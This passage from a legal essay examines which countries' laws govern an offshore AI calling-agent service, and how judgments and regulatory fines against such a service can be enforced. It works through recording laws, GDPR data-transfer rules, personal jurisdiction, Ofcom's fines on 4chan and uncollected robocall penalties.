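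*AI Agents Under EU Law* takes the stricter view that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts while it is running and nobody can trace the changes. That would be a serious problem for the zone company if its agent counted as a recruitment system, because the company rents its model and may not know when or how the supplier changes it.

The Commission has replied that the existing definitions and rules already apply to agents, though it calls its thinking on the subject "only preliminary". It has also put out a tender that includes work on testing the safety and security of agents. The Omnibus, the one chance so far to amend the Act, lists "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies in a set of codes for the bodies that assess compliance, but adds no duties specific to agents.

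Officials and scholars also disagree about the Act's enforcement powers. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to ask providers of general-purpose models to restrict, withdraw or recall them in the EU. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that, after AI systems from several laboratories broke into real companies' computers during tests, a Commission spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place". Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in Brussels, told her that the powers are less clear for models not yet on the market, because the Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the legal powers exist but the AI Office lacks resources and political backing.

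The zone company raises a different problem because its agent is on the EU market but the company is outside the EU. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office has sole charge of an agent if the same company or corporate group makes both the agent and its model. The zone company rents its model, so national authorities would normally supervise it instead. Even where the AI Office is in charge, its officials may enter and search only premises "located in the Union", and the zone company has none there. An authority in Madrid can order the company to stop offering the agent in Spain, but the order would take effect only if someone in Europe acted on it or the company chose to obey.

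## When several countries' laws apply to one act

Most of the five acts in the running example fall under the law of more than one country. Two laws overlap if both cover an act and a person can obey both, usually by following the stricter one. They conflict if obeying one means breaking the other. Overlap is common and mostly adds to a company's costs, but the rarer conflicts can leave it with no lawful option.

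### Recording the call to Chicago

Illinois's eavesdropping statute, *720 ILCS 5/14-2*, makes it a crime to secretly record a private conversation without the consent of everyone else in it, even for someone taking part. The statute covers only "surreptitious" recording, which a 2014 amendment, *Public Act 1142*, defines in terms of stealth, deception, secrecy or concealment. The legislature added that limit after the Illinois Supreme Court struck down an earlier version that also made it a crime to record openly.

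Spain lets people record their own conversations. The leading case, the Tribunal Constitucional's *STC 114/1984* (1984), concerned a journalist in Alicante who lost his job after the man at the other end of a phone call secretly taped him. The journalist argued that the tape breached his constitutional right to secrecy of communications. The court held that this right protects a conversation against outsiders, so a participant can record it without breaching the right. Sharing the recording could still violate the other person's privacy if it revealed something intimate.

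An AI agent makes the Spanish rule harder to apply because Ana was not on the line. If the agent is her tool, she was talking to the stranger through it and was allowed to record him. If the zone company records every call by default and keeps the recordings for itself, it looks more like an outsider listening in. The Illinois statute requires the stranger's consent either way.

The two laws overlap without conflicting, because Spain permits secret recording but doesn't require it. An agent that announces at the start of every call that it is recording complies with both, since the recording is then no longer secret. The announcement would also help if the agent rang someone in Madrid. Inside Privacy's *Spain's Supervisory Authority Issues New Guidance on AI-Based Voice Transcription* (2026) reports that the AEPD expects clear transparency from organisations that use AI voice transcription.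 The announcement does not make up for the stranger's lack of consent to the call itself.

The California Supreme Court dealt with a similar overlap in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006). A brokerage's staff in Georgia, where one participant's consent is enough, had secretly recorded calls with clients in California, which requires everyone's consent. The court applied California's law, since the firm could comply with both states' laws by telling clients it was recording. But it refused to award damages for past calls, because the firm might reasonably have relied on Georgia's rule.

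A company that ignores an overlap can be punished twice for the same act, because no general rule of international law stops two countries from each punishing it. Ana is at risk in Illinois too, because the statute also covers anyone who uses information they know, or reasonably should know, came from an illegal recording. Reading the transcript and acting on it could be enough.

### An American order for Ana's transcripts

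American courts take a narrow view of when two countries' laws conflict. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), London reinsurers argued that American antitrust law should not apply to them because British law allowed what they had done. The Supreme Court found no conflict, since the reinsurers could have obeyed both laws. An American demand for evidence held in the EU can come much closer to a real conflict.

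Suppose the stranger sues and wants to show that the service regularly calls people without their consent. The court in Chicago orders disclosure of the transcripts of every call Ana's agent has made. These contain Ana's personal data even though she never spoke. According to the AEPD's *AI voice transcription*, the GDPR doesn't apply to a synthetic voice, but it does apply to the call's metadata and to anything in the conversation that relates to a person, such as the flat Ana wants and what she can pay.

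Under Article 48 of the GDPR, EU countries may recognise or enforce a foreign order to hand over personal data only on the basis of an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article does not affect the GDPR's other grounds for transferring data abroad.

In the running example, article 48 hardly helps Ana. The transcripts are on American servers, so the court can address its order to the American host. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) cover only orders addressed to organisations in the EU, and treat a demand to a company in the demanding country as outside article 48, even if that company must get the data from a European subsidiary. The zone company would still need a legal basis under the GDPR to disclose Ana's data itself, but the court doesn't have to ask the zone company.

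The result is different if the zone company stores its European customers' transcripts with a host in Madrid that does enough business in Illinois for the court to have power over it. The host then needs a legal basis for disclosing the data and a separate ground for sending them out of the EU, and the American order provides neither. As a processor, the host must also tell the zone company about the order and should follow the company's instructions.

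Most of the usual legal bases for complying with the order fail. The EDPB rules out performance of a contract, and considers consent usually inappropriate when an authority is using its official powers. A legal obligation counts only if an international agreement makes the order binding. The host's legitimate interests may be enough in exceptional circumstances, but the board has said that in foreign law enforcement cases, people's rights can outweigh a company's interest in avoiding foreign penalties.

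The host may still be able to obey both the court and the GDPR. The GDPR allows occasional transfers that are necessary for legal claims, which probably covers the transcript of the Chicago call with unrelated details blacked out, but not the transcripts of every call. Whether the two conflict therefore depends largely on how much the court asks for.

The court could send its request through the Spanish authorities under the 1970 Hague convention on taking evidence abroad, but Spain has declared that it will not carry out requests for American-style pretrial disclosure of documents. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that American courts do not have to use the convention first. They should weigh how important and specific the request is, where the information originated, whether there is another way to get it, and the interests of both countries. If the judge still orders full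 disclosure, the host faces penalties in Chicago for refusing and a GDPR fine in Spain for complying.

The zone company can reduce this risk by keeping less data. The EDPB says a business can't rely on legitimate interests to store data in advance just so it can answer the police, if this is unrelated to its own commercial activity. The company can delete transcripts it no longer needs, and nobody can then order it to produce them. Once a lawsuit is in prospect, though, it may have to preserve evidence.

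### How American courts narrow their own laws

Courts can also reduce overlap by reading their own country's statutes narrowly. Under the American presumption against extraterritoriality, a statute applies abroad only if it clearly indicates that it does, as the Supreme Court held in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Without that indication, a court asks what the statute focuses on and whether the conduct relevant to that focus happened in the United States.

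The presumption does little for the zone company, because the statutes that trouble it most expressly apply abroad. The American ban on artificial voices covers callers outside the country, and in Clearview AI's case the Upper Tribunal in Britain read article 3 of the GDPR as similarly explicit. Illinois has a similar presumption for its own statutes, but the stranger was speaking in Chicago, and the state's criminal code covers offences committed even partly in Illinois.

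If a statute is ambiguous, American courts may also consider comity, the respect that one state's courts show for another state's laws and interests. The main modern case is *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), about a worldwide vitamin cartel. Buyers in Ukraine, Australia, Ecuador and Panama had bought vitamins outside the United States and sued in American courts for triple damages. The Supreme Court assumed that their losses were independent of the cartel's effects on American buyers. It held that American antitrust law did not cover those losses, because it reads ambiguous statutes to avoid unreasonable interference with other nations' authority.

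The cartel's members in *Empagran* could have obeyed every country's law by not fixing prices, so under *Hartford* there was no conflict. But Germany, Canada and other governments had told the Court that American damages would undermine their amnesty programmes, which reward companies for confessing. *Empagran* therefore treats overlap alone as a possible harm. That seems right, because a stricter foreign law can defeat a country's deliberate choice to be lenient even when nobody has to break either law.

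Like *Empagran*, the 2018 Restatement keeps reasonableness only as an aid to interpreting statutes. This could matter for an agent service if someone in Lyon sued in the United States over an AI call and argued that the zone company was "within the United States" because it used American servers. The statute doesn't settle whether renting servers there is enough, and a court could rely on comity to leave the call to French law.

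### Svantesson's alternative to territory

Dan Svantesson, a law professor at Bond University in Australia, thinks that territory is the wrong starting point. He argued in *A New Jurisprudential Framework for Jurisdiction* (2015) that it only ever stood in for more basic considerations, and stands in badly for them online. Unless international law obliges a state to act, he would let it exercise jurisdiction only on three conditions:

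1. There is a substantial connection between the matter and the state.
2. The state has a legitimate interest in the matter.
3. Exercising jurisdiction is reasonable, given the balance between the state's interests and other interests.

Ben's 200 emails (act 4) are a good case for this test, because they involve Canada, Honduras, the United States and Australia.

Australia easily meets the conditions. All the recipients were there, it has a clear interest in protecting them from spam, and Ben has little ground to object because he asked for Sydney. The United States probably fails the first condition, since its only link is equipment that the zone company rents and could quickly move. Honduras has a real connection through the company, but little interest in spam sent to Australian builders.

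Whether to apply Canada's law is the closest question. Ben's firm is there, and Canada has a legitimate interest in not becoming a base for spammers. But Australia already protects the recipients, so a second set of consent rules would add cost but little protection. Canada's exemption for messages to listed countries leads to much the same result. If Australia had no spam law, the balance would favour applying Canada's law.

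The test works well here but is less useful for the call to Chicago. Illinois has a strong claim because the stranger was there, and Spain has a fair claim because Ana is in Spain, so both could pass the test.

The main objection is that nobody can be sure of the result in advance. Judges may also give their own country's interests too much weight. In *Empagran*, the Supreme Court rejected case-by-case weighing of foreign interests as too complex to be workable. Svantesson could fairly reply that territorial tests are no clearer for an email that touches four countries, but that doesn't help Ben decide whether to send it.

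Legislatures can do this weighing better than judges because they can do it once and publish the answer, as Canada did with its list of countries. Svantesson has suggested a similar "layered approach" for privacy law, in which some parts of a statute apply to more foreign companies than others. A ban on abusing personal data could apply to almost any foreign company, while administrative duties, such as appointing a data protection officer, would apply only to companies with closer ties to the country. Under such a statute, the zone company could not abuse the data of the people in Lyon, but might be exempt from some administrative duties.

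### How an agent could tell which law applies

Ben can ask a lawyer before he sends 200 emails, but an agent that makes dozens of calls a day has to work out which country's law to follow each time, often in seconds. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* suggests that the agent could identify the jurisdiction from real-time geolocation, information about the user or deployer, and contracts that name a jurisdiction. It could get the rules from a legal database or from its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The paper leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which jurisdiction counts. Leaving it to users would be a mistake, because Ana could choose a country with no rule on recording.

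All three kinds of information mostly describe the agent's side. Geolocation shows Ana is in Madrid, her account shows she pays with a Spanish card, and the contract binds only her and the company. None of this shows where the stranger is, and the paper acknowledges that the location of affected third parties complicates matters.

The recipient's phone number is weak evidence of where he is. A Chicago area code shows where a carrier first issued the number, but Americans can keep a mobile number when they move and take the phone with them when they travel. An email address is even weaker evidence. An ending like ".au" suggests Australia, but "gmail.com" gives no hint of the country, and the recipient may open the message in another country. The Australian and Canadian spam laws allow for some reasonable mistakes about location, but the American ban on artificial voices doesn't.

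The agent could ask the stranger where he is. That works for recording, because the agent can ask before it starts to record. For the ban on artificial voices, the agent would have to ask in writing first, because asking aloud would already use an artificial voice.

A model that isn't told which country is relevant tends to assume one. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, put 60 questions about matters such as tax and labour rights to seven models, in English and in Chinese, without naming a country. The models often compared several countries or answered in general terms. When told to give a single answer, they used American rules in 74.5% of their replies to questions in English and Chinese rules in 53.3% of their replies to questions in Chinese. An agent about to place a call also has to settle on a single answer, because it can't act on a comparison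 or a general statement. The study did not cover Spanish, but Ana's language would be a particularly poor guide to which country is relevant, because Spanish is the official language of about twenty countries. Wang and Suresh recommend that systems ask for the location, or at least state which country they have assumed.

Models answer more accurately when a question names one jurisdiction than when they must tell several apart. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same facts under the law of China, California and Germany. For example, if a 16-year-old buys an online membership, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval in China, the minor may be able to cancel it in California, and it may need a legal representative's consent in Germany. When a question named one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each got at least 98% right. When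 they had to match several conclusions to the right jurisdictions, Claude got every match right in 86.9% of cases, GPT in 43.7% and Gemini in 40.5%.

Those numbers need some caution, because a question entered the test only if three other models, including earlier versions of GPT and Gemini, had agreed on the answer. This makes the near-perfect scores less impressive and the newer versions' trouble with matching rather puzzling. Stronger models have come out since. Still, the results favour a design in which ordinary software works out the location and gives the model one country's rules at a time, so the model never has to keep three legal systems apart.

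If the location remains unknown, the agent can follow the strictest rule that might apply. This is easy for recording, since it takes one sentence at the start of a call. It is much more restrictive for the calls themselves, because an agent that followed the American rule on artificial voices everywhere would have to give up many private calls that European law allows. Following the strictest rule also fails when laws conflict, as with a broad American order to the host in Madrid, and the company should have a lawyer decide those cases.

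## What a court or regulator can compel abroad

To sue the zone company for $1,500 over Ana's call (act 3), the stranger in Chicago needs an American court with power over the company. If he wins and the company doesn't pay, he needs a court with power over its money, which may be in another country.

### Whether an American court can hear the claim

A company's home courts can hear any claim against it, but courts elsewhere can generally hear only claims connected with what it did there. For wrongs committed from a distance, many American courts use the "purposeful direction" test from *Calder v. Jones* (1984), in which an actress in California sued over a magazine article that journalists had written in Florida. The defendant must have acted intentionally, aimed the act expressly at the court's state, and caused harm that it knew someone would suffer there.

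A phone call usually passes the test, because the caller chooses whom to call. If the agent called the stranger about a flat in Chicago, it aimed the call at Illinois. But if he had moved to Denver and kept his Chicago number, Colorado's courts might refuse to hear his case because the company didn't know he was there, and Illinois's courts might refuse because the harm happened elsewhere.

Rule 4(k)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a federal court count a foreign defendant's contacts with the whole country if the claim arises under federal law, such as the ban on artificial voices, and no single state's courts could hear the case. The Seventh Circuit, whose decisions bind federal judges in Chicago, held in 2001 that a claimant need not rule out all fifty states. A defendant that wants to avoid the rule has to name a state where it could be sued, which amounts to accepting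 a lawsuit there. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution restricts federal courts less than state courts in cases against foreign defendants. But Congress had passed a statute about the defendants in *Fuld*, so it is unclear how much the decision adds to Rule 4(k)(2).

A company that offers the same service everywhere might argue that it targets no particular place. Shopify, a Canadian company that processes payments for online shops, made this argument in *Briskin v. Shopify*. Briskin, a Californian, alleged that Shopify had installed tracking software on his device and taken his personal data. He lost before the trial judge and again before three Ninth Circuit judges, but on 21 April 2025 a larger panel of the same court ruled that he could sue in California. The judges answered yes to the three questions listed in Bloomberg Law's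 *Shopify En Banc Loss Opens Courthouse Doors for E-Commerce Cases*: whether Shopify had aimed its conduct at California, whether the claims arose from that conduct, and whether it was fair to make Shopify defend itself there.

The Ninth Circuit used to require signs that a company treated the state where it was sued differently from other places. The court dropped that requirement because a company could otherwise direct its business at every state and avoid being sued in any of them. Public Citizen's *En Banc Ninth Circuit Rejects Differential Targeting Requirement for E-Commerce Personal Jurisdiction* reports that it is now enough for the company's contacts with the state to be its "own choice" and not random or fortuitous.

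Critics think the Ninth Circuit's decision means a website can be sued wherever its visitors happen to be. In the title of his post, law professor Eric Goldman accused the court of taking a "wrecking ball" to the law (Goldman, 2025), and the law firm alert *Ninth Circuit Privacy Ruling Could Be Used to Expand Potential Forums* (2025) called the decision an outlier. The criticism has some force for a site that doesn't know who is visiting, but it is weaker for an agent service, which knows where its customers' cards come from and which numbers it dials. If Ana lived in Los Angeles, the zone company would have little chance of keeping her privacy claim out of California.

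### Harm in an EU country

Under article 7 of Brussels I, a person who suffers a wrong can sue in the EU country where the harmful event occurred. In 1976, the European Court held that this means either the place where the defendant acted or the place where the damage happened, and that the claimant can choose between them. The case concerned a French mine that had discharged salt into the Rhine and damaged a Dutch nursery. The rule covers only defendants based in the EU. If a founder ran the zone company from a flat in Berlin, a person in Lyon could use this rule.

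If a company really is based in Honduras, each EU country applies its own jurisdiction rules, which are often broad. Spanish courts can hear a claim if the harmful event occurred in Spain. Article 14 of the French Civil Code lets a French citizen sue a foreigner in France even if nothing happened there. A claimant can therefore usually find a European court to hear the case. But courts outside the EU seldom accept the claimant's nationality as sufficient grounds for jurisdiction, so a French judgment based on Article 14 alone may be unenforceable there.

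### Collecting a private judgment in another country

Recognition means that a court accepts a foreign judgment, so that local officials can enforce it. The court checks that the foreign court had a proper basis for jurisdiction, that the defendant had notice, that nobody obtained the judgment by fraud, and that enforcing it would not offend local public policy. It normally doesn't rehear the case. Many courts accept only orders to pay money. California, for example, enforces foreign money awards but not injunctions, according to Baker McKenzie. An order for the zone company to stop making calls would therefore be much harder to enforce abroad than an order to pay $1,500.

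In *Facebook v. Guerbuez*, a court in California awarded Facebook about $873 million against Adam Guerbuez, who lived in Montreal. He had used other people's Facebook accounts to send more than four million spam messages. Facebook sued under the CAN-SPAM Act, which lets internet services claim damages and the government seek penalties. Guerbuez did not defend the case, and in November 2008 the judge awarded $100 for each message and then doubled the total.

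Guerbuez objected in Quebec that the sum was punitive and contrary to public order. Under Quebec's Civil Code, the test is whether the outcome is manifestly inconsistent with public order "as understood in international relations". That test is much easier for a foreign judgment to pass than one requiring that a Quebec judge would have awarded the same amount. The Quebec Superior Court recognised the judgment in September 2010, which gave Facebook a valid claim, but Guerbuez had already declared himself bankrupt and could not pay it.

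Countries disagree most about when the foreign court had a proper basis for jurisdiction. In Canada, a "real and substantial connection" between the case and the foreign court is enough. In *Beals v. Saldanha* (2003), some Ontario residents sold a plot of land in Florida for $8,000 and then ignored a lawsuit over it. The Supreme Court of Canada enforced the Florida judgment, which had grown to about C$800,000 with interest. Ben, in Toronto, could therefore have a foreign judgment enforced against him even if he ignored the lawsuit.

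English courts, by contrast, generally require the defendant to have been present in the foreign country or to have submitted to its courts, for example by arguing the merits of the case. If the zone company had a bank account in London, its best defence to the Chicago lawsuit would be to ignore it, but if the account were in Toronto, ignoring the lawsuit could cost the company the money in it.

The size of the award can also matter. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which Parliament passed mainly in response to American antitrust cases, bars courts from enforcing foreign judgments for multiplied damages. If the Chicago court tripled the stranger's $500, he could find it harder to collect anything in London than if it had awarded only the $500. In 1992, Germany's Federal Court of Justice recognised the compensation in a Californian judgment but not the $400,000 in punitive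 damages.

### Why fines are different

Courts have long refused to collect other countries' fines and taxes. Enforcing a private judgment settles a debt between two parties, but a judge who enforces a foreign fine helps another government exercise its power, and would have to help every government or decide which ones deserve it. The American states that have adopted the uniform statute on foreign money judgments exclude fines, penalties and taxes from it.

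The leading test for whether a law is penal comes from *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892). A New York statute made company officers liable for the company's debts if they signed false reports. A creditor won under it and tried to collect in Maryland, whose courts refused because they considered the statute penal. The Supreme Court disagreed. It asked whether the law's purpose was to punish an offence against the public or to give a remedy to the person injured, and decided that this statute gave the creditor a remedy.

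On that test the stranger's $500 is a private remedy, although Congress set the amount partly to deter callers. The €20 million fines that European authorities imposed on Clearview AI, which remain unpaid, are public penalties. If the Australian regulator won a A$660,000 penalty against Ben's firm over his emails to Sydney (act 4), it probably could not collect the money in Ontario, but an Australian company that won the same sum from him in damages probably could.

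Regulators can sometimes avoid the rule against enforcing foreign penalties by seeking compensation instead. In 1996 the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the enforcement of a judgment the US government had won for the cost of cleaning up a waste site. A privacy authority that obtained refunds for customers might be able to enforce them abroad on the same reasoning, but the GDPR's main sanction is a fine payable to the state.

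### Yahoo and the enforcing state's own values

A court can refuse on public policy grounds to enforce a foreign judgment, even one from a private lawsuit. In 2000 two French groups, LICRA and the Union of French Jewish Students, sued Yahoo in Paris because people in France could view Nazi memorabilia on its auction site. The French judge ordered Yahoo to do everything possible to keep French users from seeing the items, and threatened a penalty of 100,000 francs a day if it did not comply. Yahoo then sued the groups in California. In 2001 a federal judge, Jeremy Fogel, declared that American courts could not enforce the order because it conflicted with the First Amendment's protection of speech. In 2008 Fogel awarded Facebook $873 million, and a Canadian court enforced that judgment.

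Yahoo lost its victory in 2006, when the Ninth Circuit dismissed the case by six votes to five. Three of the six judges thought the dispute was not ready for decision because the French groups had not tried to collect anything, and the other three thought the California court had no jurisdiction over the groups. American courts therefore never settled whether the French order was enforceable. Yahoo had already banned Nazi items from its auctions in 2001.

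A public policy defense would rarely help the zone company. American law also forbids unwanted robocalls and enforces promises, so an American judge would not object on that ground to a Spanish judgment awarding Ana €600. A judgment ordering a company to delete true statements about someone would be easier to challenge.

### Whether Honduras or the zone would enforce a judgment

The zone company keeps its assets in Próspera, so the stranger may have to go there. The zone relies on private arbitration for most disputes. Arbitrators get their authority from the parties' agreement, and the stranger has no agreement with the company, so an arbitration centre would have no basis for hearing him unless the company consented. The centre also has no bailiffs. The zone could write a rule on recognising foreign judgments, but since the 2024 ruling a Honduran official would have little reason to obey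 it.

His better route is through the ordinary Honduran courts, which have a procedure for admitting foreign judgments. They have no obvious motive to protect a Próspera company, given that the state attorney has accused the zone's executives of treason. The bigger problem is that a Honduran lawyer would cost him far more than $1,500. A class action could justify the expense, because the claim would be worth at least $5 million if the agent service had made 10,000 such calls.

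An arbitration award would be easier to enforce than a court judgment. Honduras belongs to the New York Convention, under which more than 170 countries enforce one another's awards. If Ben had agreed with the zone company to arbitrate in Toronto, he could take his award to a Honduran or American court. The arbitration clause would protect him best if it named a city outside the zone, because a Honduran court might refuse to recognise a tribunal created under the zone's own rules.

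Other zones have more reliable courts, but that doesn't always help the claimant. The Dubai International Financial Centre's courts enforce foreign money judgments on broadly English principles. If the zone company moved there and ignored the Chicago lawsuit, the stranger could fail to enforce a judgment against it because the company was never present in Illinois and never submitted to the courts there.

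### Ofcom and 4chan

Ofcom, the British communications regulator and a member of the DRCF, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers services with users in Britain wherever the provider is. Its fines against 4chan, an American message board with no British office, staff or assets, are an early test of how much it can collect abroad. Ofcom asked 4chan for a risk assessment and revenue figures, received neither, and fined it £20,000 in October 2025, plus daily penalties. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000, mostly for failing to use age checks to keep children away from pornography. 4chan refused to pay, according to Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines*.

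4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025. They argued that its demands violated their constitutional rights, and they objected to receiving them by email instead of through the US-UK treaty on legal assistance, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void*. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. American law generally shields foreign governments and their agencies from lawsuits, with an exception for commercial activity, and he held that Ofcom's conduct was regulatory, not commercial. He objected that the forums wanted to use the courts as "a sword against Ofcom" and not as a shield, Curcio (2026) reports in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*.

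The ruling left this protection intact. Contreras noted that Ofcom would probably have to come to an American court to collect, and that American courts generally reject foreign judgments that violate the Constitution and need not enforce penal ones. These remarks were not part of the decision, and the fullest account of them comes from 4chan's lawyer, in Byrne (2026), *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. But the remarks are conventional law, and the rule on penal judgments alone would probably stop Ofcom from collecting.

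By 6 October 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines worth more than £7 million on 11 providers but had collected only £135,000, less than 2%, from two of them, according to a letter from its online safety director to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths, 2026). Most of the providers were small and overseas, and Griffiths expects larger firms to pay more readily. He says some providers have deliberately incorporated where the corporate register requires little information, which makes it harder to find anyone to sue. Two weeks later, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that if foreign courts get in the way, at some point "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money".

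Ofcom has achieved more than the fines it has collected suggest, though. Of the nine providers that had not paid, four had blocked British users and three had changed nothing, according to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). In September a pornography provider introduced age checks as Ofcom fined it £730,000 (Ofcom, 2026). Byrne, who has good reason to stress resistance, counts only four refusals among the roughly 200 American platforms that received Ofcom's demands. Many companies evidently cooperate even though Ofcom would struggle to collect fines from them, perhaps because they want British customers or expect to have British assets one day.

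### American bills against foreign speech orders

Some American legislators want to go further than refusing to enforce foreign orders. Congress did something similar in the SPEECH Act of 2010, which bars American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that don't meet First Amendment standards.

Wyoming's House passed the GRANITE Act by 46 votes to 12 on 23 February 2026. The bill would have let people sue foreign states over censorship orders for $1 million per violation or 10% of the defendant's American revenue, whichever was greater. The state's Senate Judiciary Committee worried that this clashed with the federal law on foreign governments' immunity, which only Congress can change, as the bill's advocate, Byrne, concedes in *The Diet GRANITE Act* (2026). LegiList's *Wyoming GRANITE Act* (2026) lists the bill as failed on 3 March. Wyoming legislators have a new draft for 2027.

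The federal GRANITE Act, introduced in the House on 27 August 2026, would forbid any American court to enforce a foreign judgment, fine or order based on a censorship law, and would remove foreign states' immunity in these cases. Its remedy is narrower, because an American who sued could win only a declaration that the foreign order is unenforceable, according to R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026), which supports the bill. The Senate has a companion bill, and the House has a rival one called the HOMEFRONT Act. None had become law by early December, and any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

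The federal bill would change less than its supporters suggest, since American courts already refuse to enforce foreign fines. Its main benefit would be that a company like 4chan could get a ruling at once, without waiting for the regulator to try to collect. It would do little for the zone company, which isn't American and whose likely offences are unwanted calls and misuse of data. The company might argue that a European fine for failing to disclose an AI caller penalises speech, but that would be hard to argue in the United States, which already requires artificial-voice calls to identify who is responsible.

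### What remains within reach

A regulator that can't collect a fine in Honduras can wait until the company's people leave the country. In August 2024 French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, when his plane landed near Paris, although the company is based in Dubai. One of the accusations was that Telegram had refused to hand over information. Britain's Online Safety Act also allows criminal charges against managers in some cases when a company refuses to provide information. But police don't normally arrest people for a company's unpaid fine, so the zone company's founders could probably still visit Spain without being arrested after ignoring the AEPD, unless prosecutors there found a crime.

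Even with no foreign bank account, the company is owed money abroad whenever a foreign card processor holds customers' payments for a few days before passing them on. In many countries, a court can order whoever owes money to a debtor to pay the creditor instead. If Ana's payments went through a Spanish processor, she might recover her €600 in Madrid without involving anyone in Honduras. Regulators also put pressure directly on carriers and banks, as they have long done against spammers and telemarketers.

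Regulators can act against a foreign service through app stores and internet providers, which have assets to lose in the regulator's country. The EU's market surveillance rules let an authority order providers of online services to restrict access to a seller's site if a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works. In Britain, Ofcom can ask a court to cut a service off from payments and advertising, or to have it blocked. These orders are available only while the service is breaking its duties, so a site that blocks British users or adds age checks can leave an earlier fine unpaid without facing such an order. Griffiths asked the Lords committee to consider allowing the orders for non-payment alone.

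Blocking works less well against an agent service than against a message board. If Britain blocked the zone company's website and app, people there would find it harder to subscribe, although some could get around the block with a VPN, which disguises a user's location. The block would not affect Ana, in Madrid, and her agent could still call a phone in Leeds.

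## What enforcement against spam and telemarketing achieved

Illegal robocallers and spammers were contacting Americans from abroad, or through foreign companies, long before anyone sold AI agents. Regulators have collected very little of the money they demanded from them. Regulators have done better by going after the phone carriers, hosting firms and banks that the robocallers and spammers depended on, although the calls and emails have usually come back in some form.

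### Fines on the callers

In August 2023 the FCC fined Sumco Panama and nine related companies $299,997,000, then its largest robocall fine. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2023), the companies placed more than five billion calls to about 550 million phones in three months of 2021. A recording offered to extend a car warranty that did not exist, and people who pressed 1 reached someone selling a new service contract. The calls showed numbers with the recipient's area code, so they looked local.

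The FCC calculated the fine from a sample of 33,333 calls, at $9,000 each. None of the companies replied or paid. The group included Panamanian and Hungarian companies, but its main organisers lived in California. Two of them, Roy Cox and Aaron Michael Jones, had kept telemarketing despite permanent court bans. In September 2023 the FCC passed the unpaid fine to the Justice Department, because the FCC can't sue to collect it.

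Ohio had sued many of the same people and companies in July 2022. On 11 August 2026 a federal court ordered Jones and others to pay the state $83.7 million, according to TCPAWorld's *Aaron Michael Jones Ordered to Pay $83,716,500.00 Within 10 Days* (2026). It was a default judgment, which a court gives when defendants don't contest the case. The defendants are unlikely to pay voluntarily, since they ignored the lawsuit for four years.

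Unpaid fines are normal in this field. Techdirt's *Just $6,790 Of $208 Million In Robocall Fines Have Been Collected* (2019) reported the best-known figure, about three cents collected per thousand dollars of fines. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) states that neither the FCC nor the Attorney General collected any fines under the robocall statute in 2024. It lists ten unpaid fines, totaling about $900 million, that the FCC had referred to the Justice Department since 2018.

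The Justice Department had actively pursued only two of the first nine cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. It often couldn't find the callers or gave other cases priority. The briefing lists a $9.9 million recovery from an Idaho man in 2024. The FCC reported no collections that year, so the department had probably won a judgment but not yet received the money. In another case, it agreed to a $10 million penalty with a company, then suspended payment because the company couldn't afford it.

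The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which runs the national do-not-call list, has a better record. It had collected $121 million of $1.5 billion by early 2019, about 8%, according to Fox News' *The FCC has fined robocallers $208 million*. The law firm Orrick (2026) puts the total at nearly $400 million since the list began in 2003. One likely reason is that the FTC can ask a judge to freeze a defendant's assets at the start of a case, before the defendant can move the money. That would not help against the zone company, which has no assets in the United States.

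### Fines without a jury

For two years it was unclear whether the FCC could keep imposing fines. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for securities fraud in its own proceedings, because the Constitution guarantees a jury trial in such cases. AT&T and other mobile carriers then made the same argument against FCC fines of nearly $200 million over their handling of customers' location data. One federal appeals court agreed with AT&T, and two others upheld the fines.

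On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC. It reasoned that an FCC fine does not bind anyone until the Justice Department sues and wins a trial, at which the defendant can have a jury and the FCC's findings carry no weight. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) lists the consequences: an unpaid fine accrues no interest, there is no penalty for not paying, and the FCC may not hold the fine against the company in other proceedings unless a court has ordered payment. The Justice Department has five years to sue, so its deadline in the Sumco case is August 2028.

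The FCC thus kept its power to fine because its fines are so weak. The Congressional Research Service expects more companies may now refuse to pay and wait for a lawsuit. If the FCC fined the zone company for its agents' calls, the company could do the same, and the government would have to prove its case from the beginning.

Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the FCC when it fined Sumco, asked Congress to let the agency go to court and collect its own fines, according to Manatt's *FCC Reaches New Heights With $300M Robocall Fine*. Six senators proposed this in the *FCC Legal Enforcement Act* (2025), but in May 2026 it was still only an option for Congress to consider. Industry witnesses have also blamed the Justice Department's priorities. A lawyer for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Agencies Need to do More on Robocalls, Senate Hears* that the FCC's efforts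 "run out of steam" without the department. More lawsuits would help only against callers with money in the United States.

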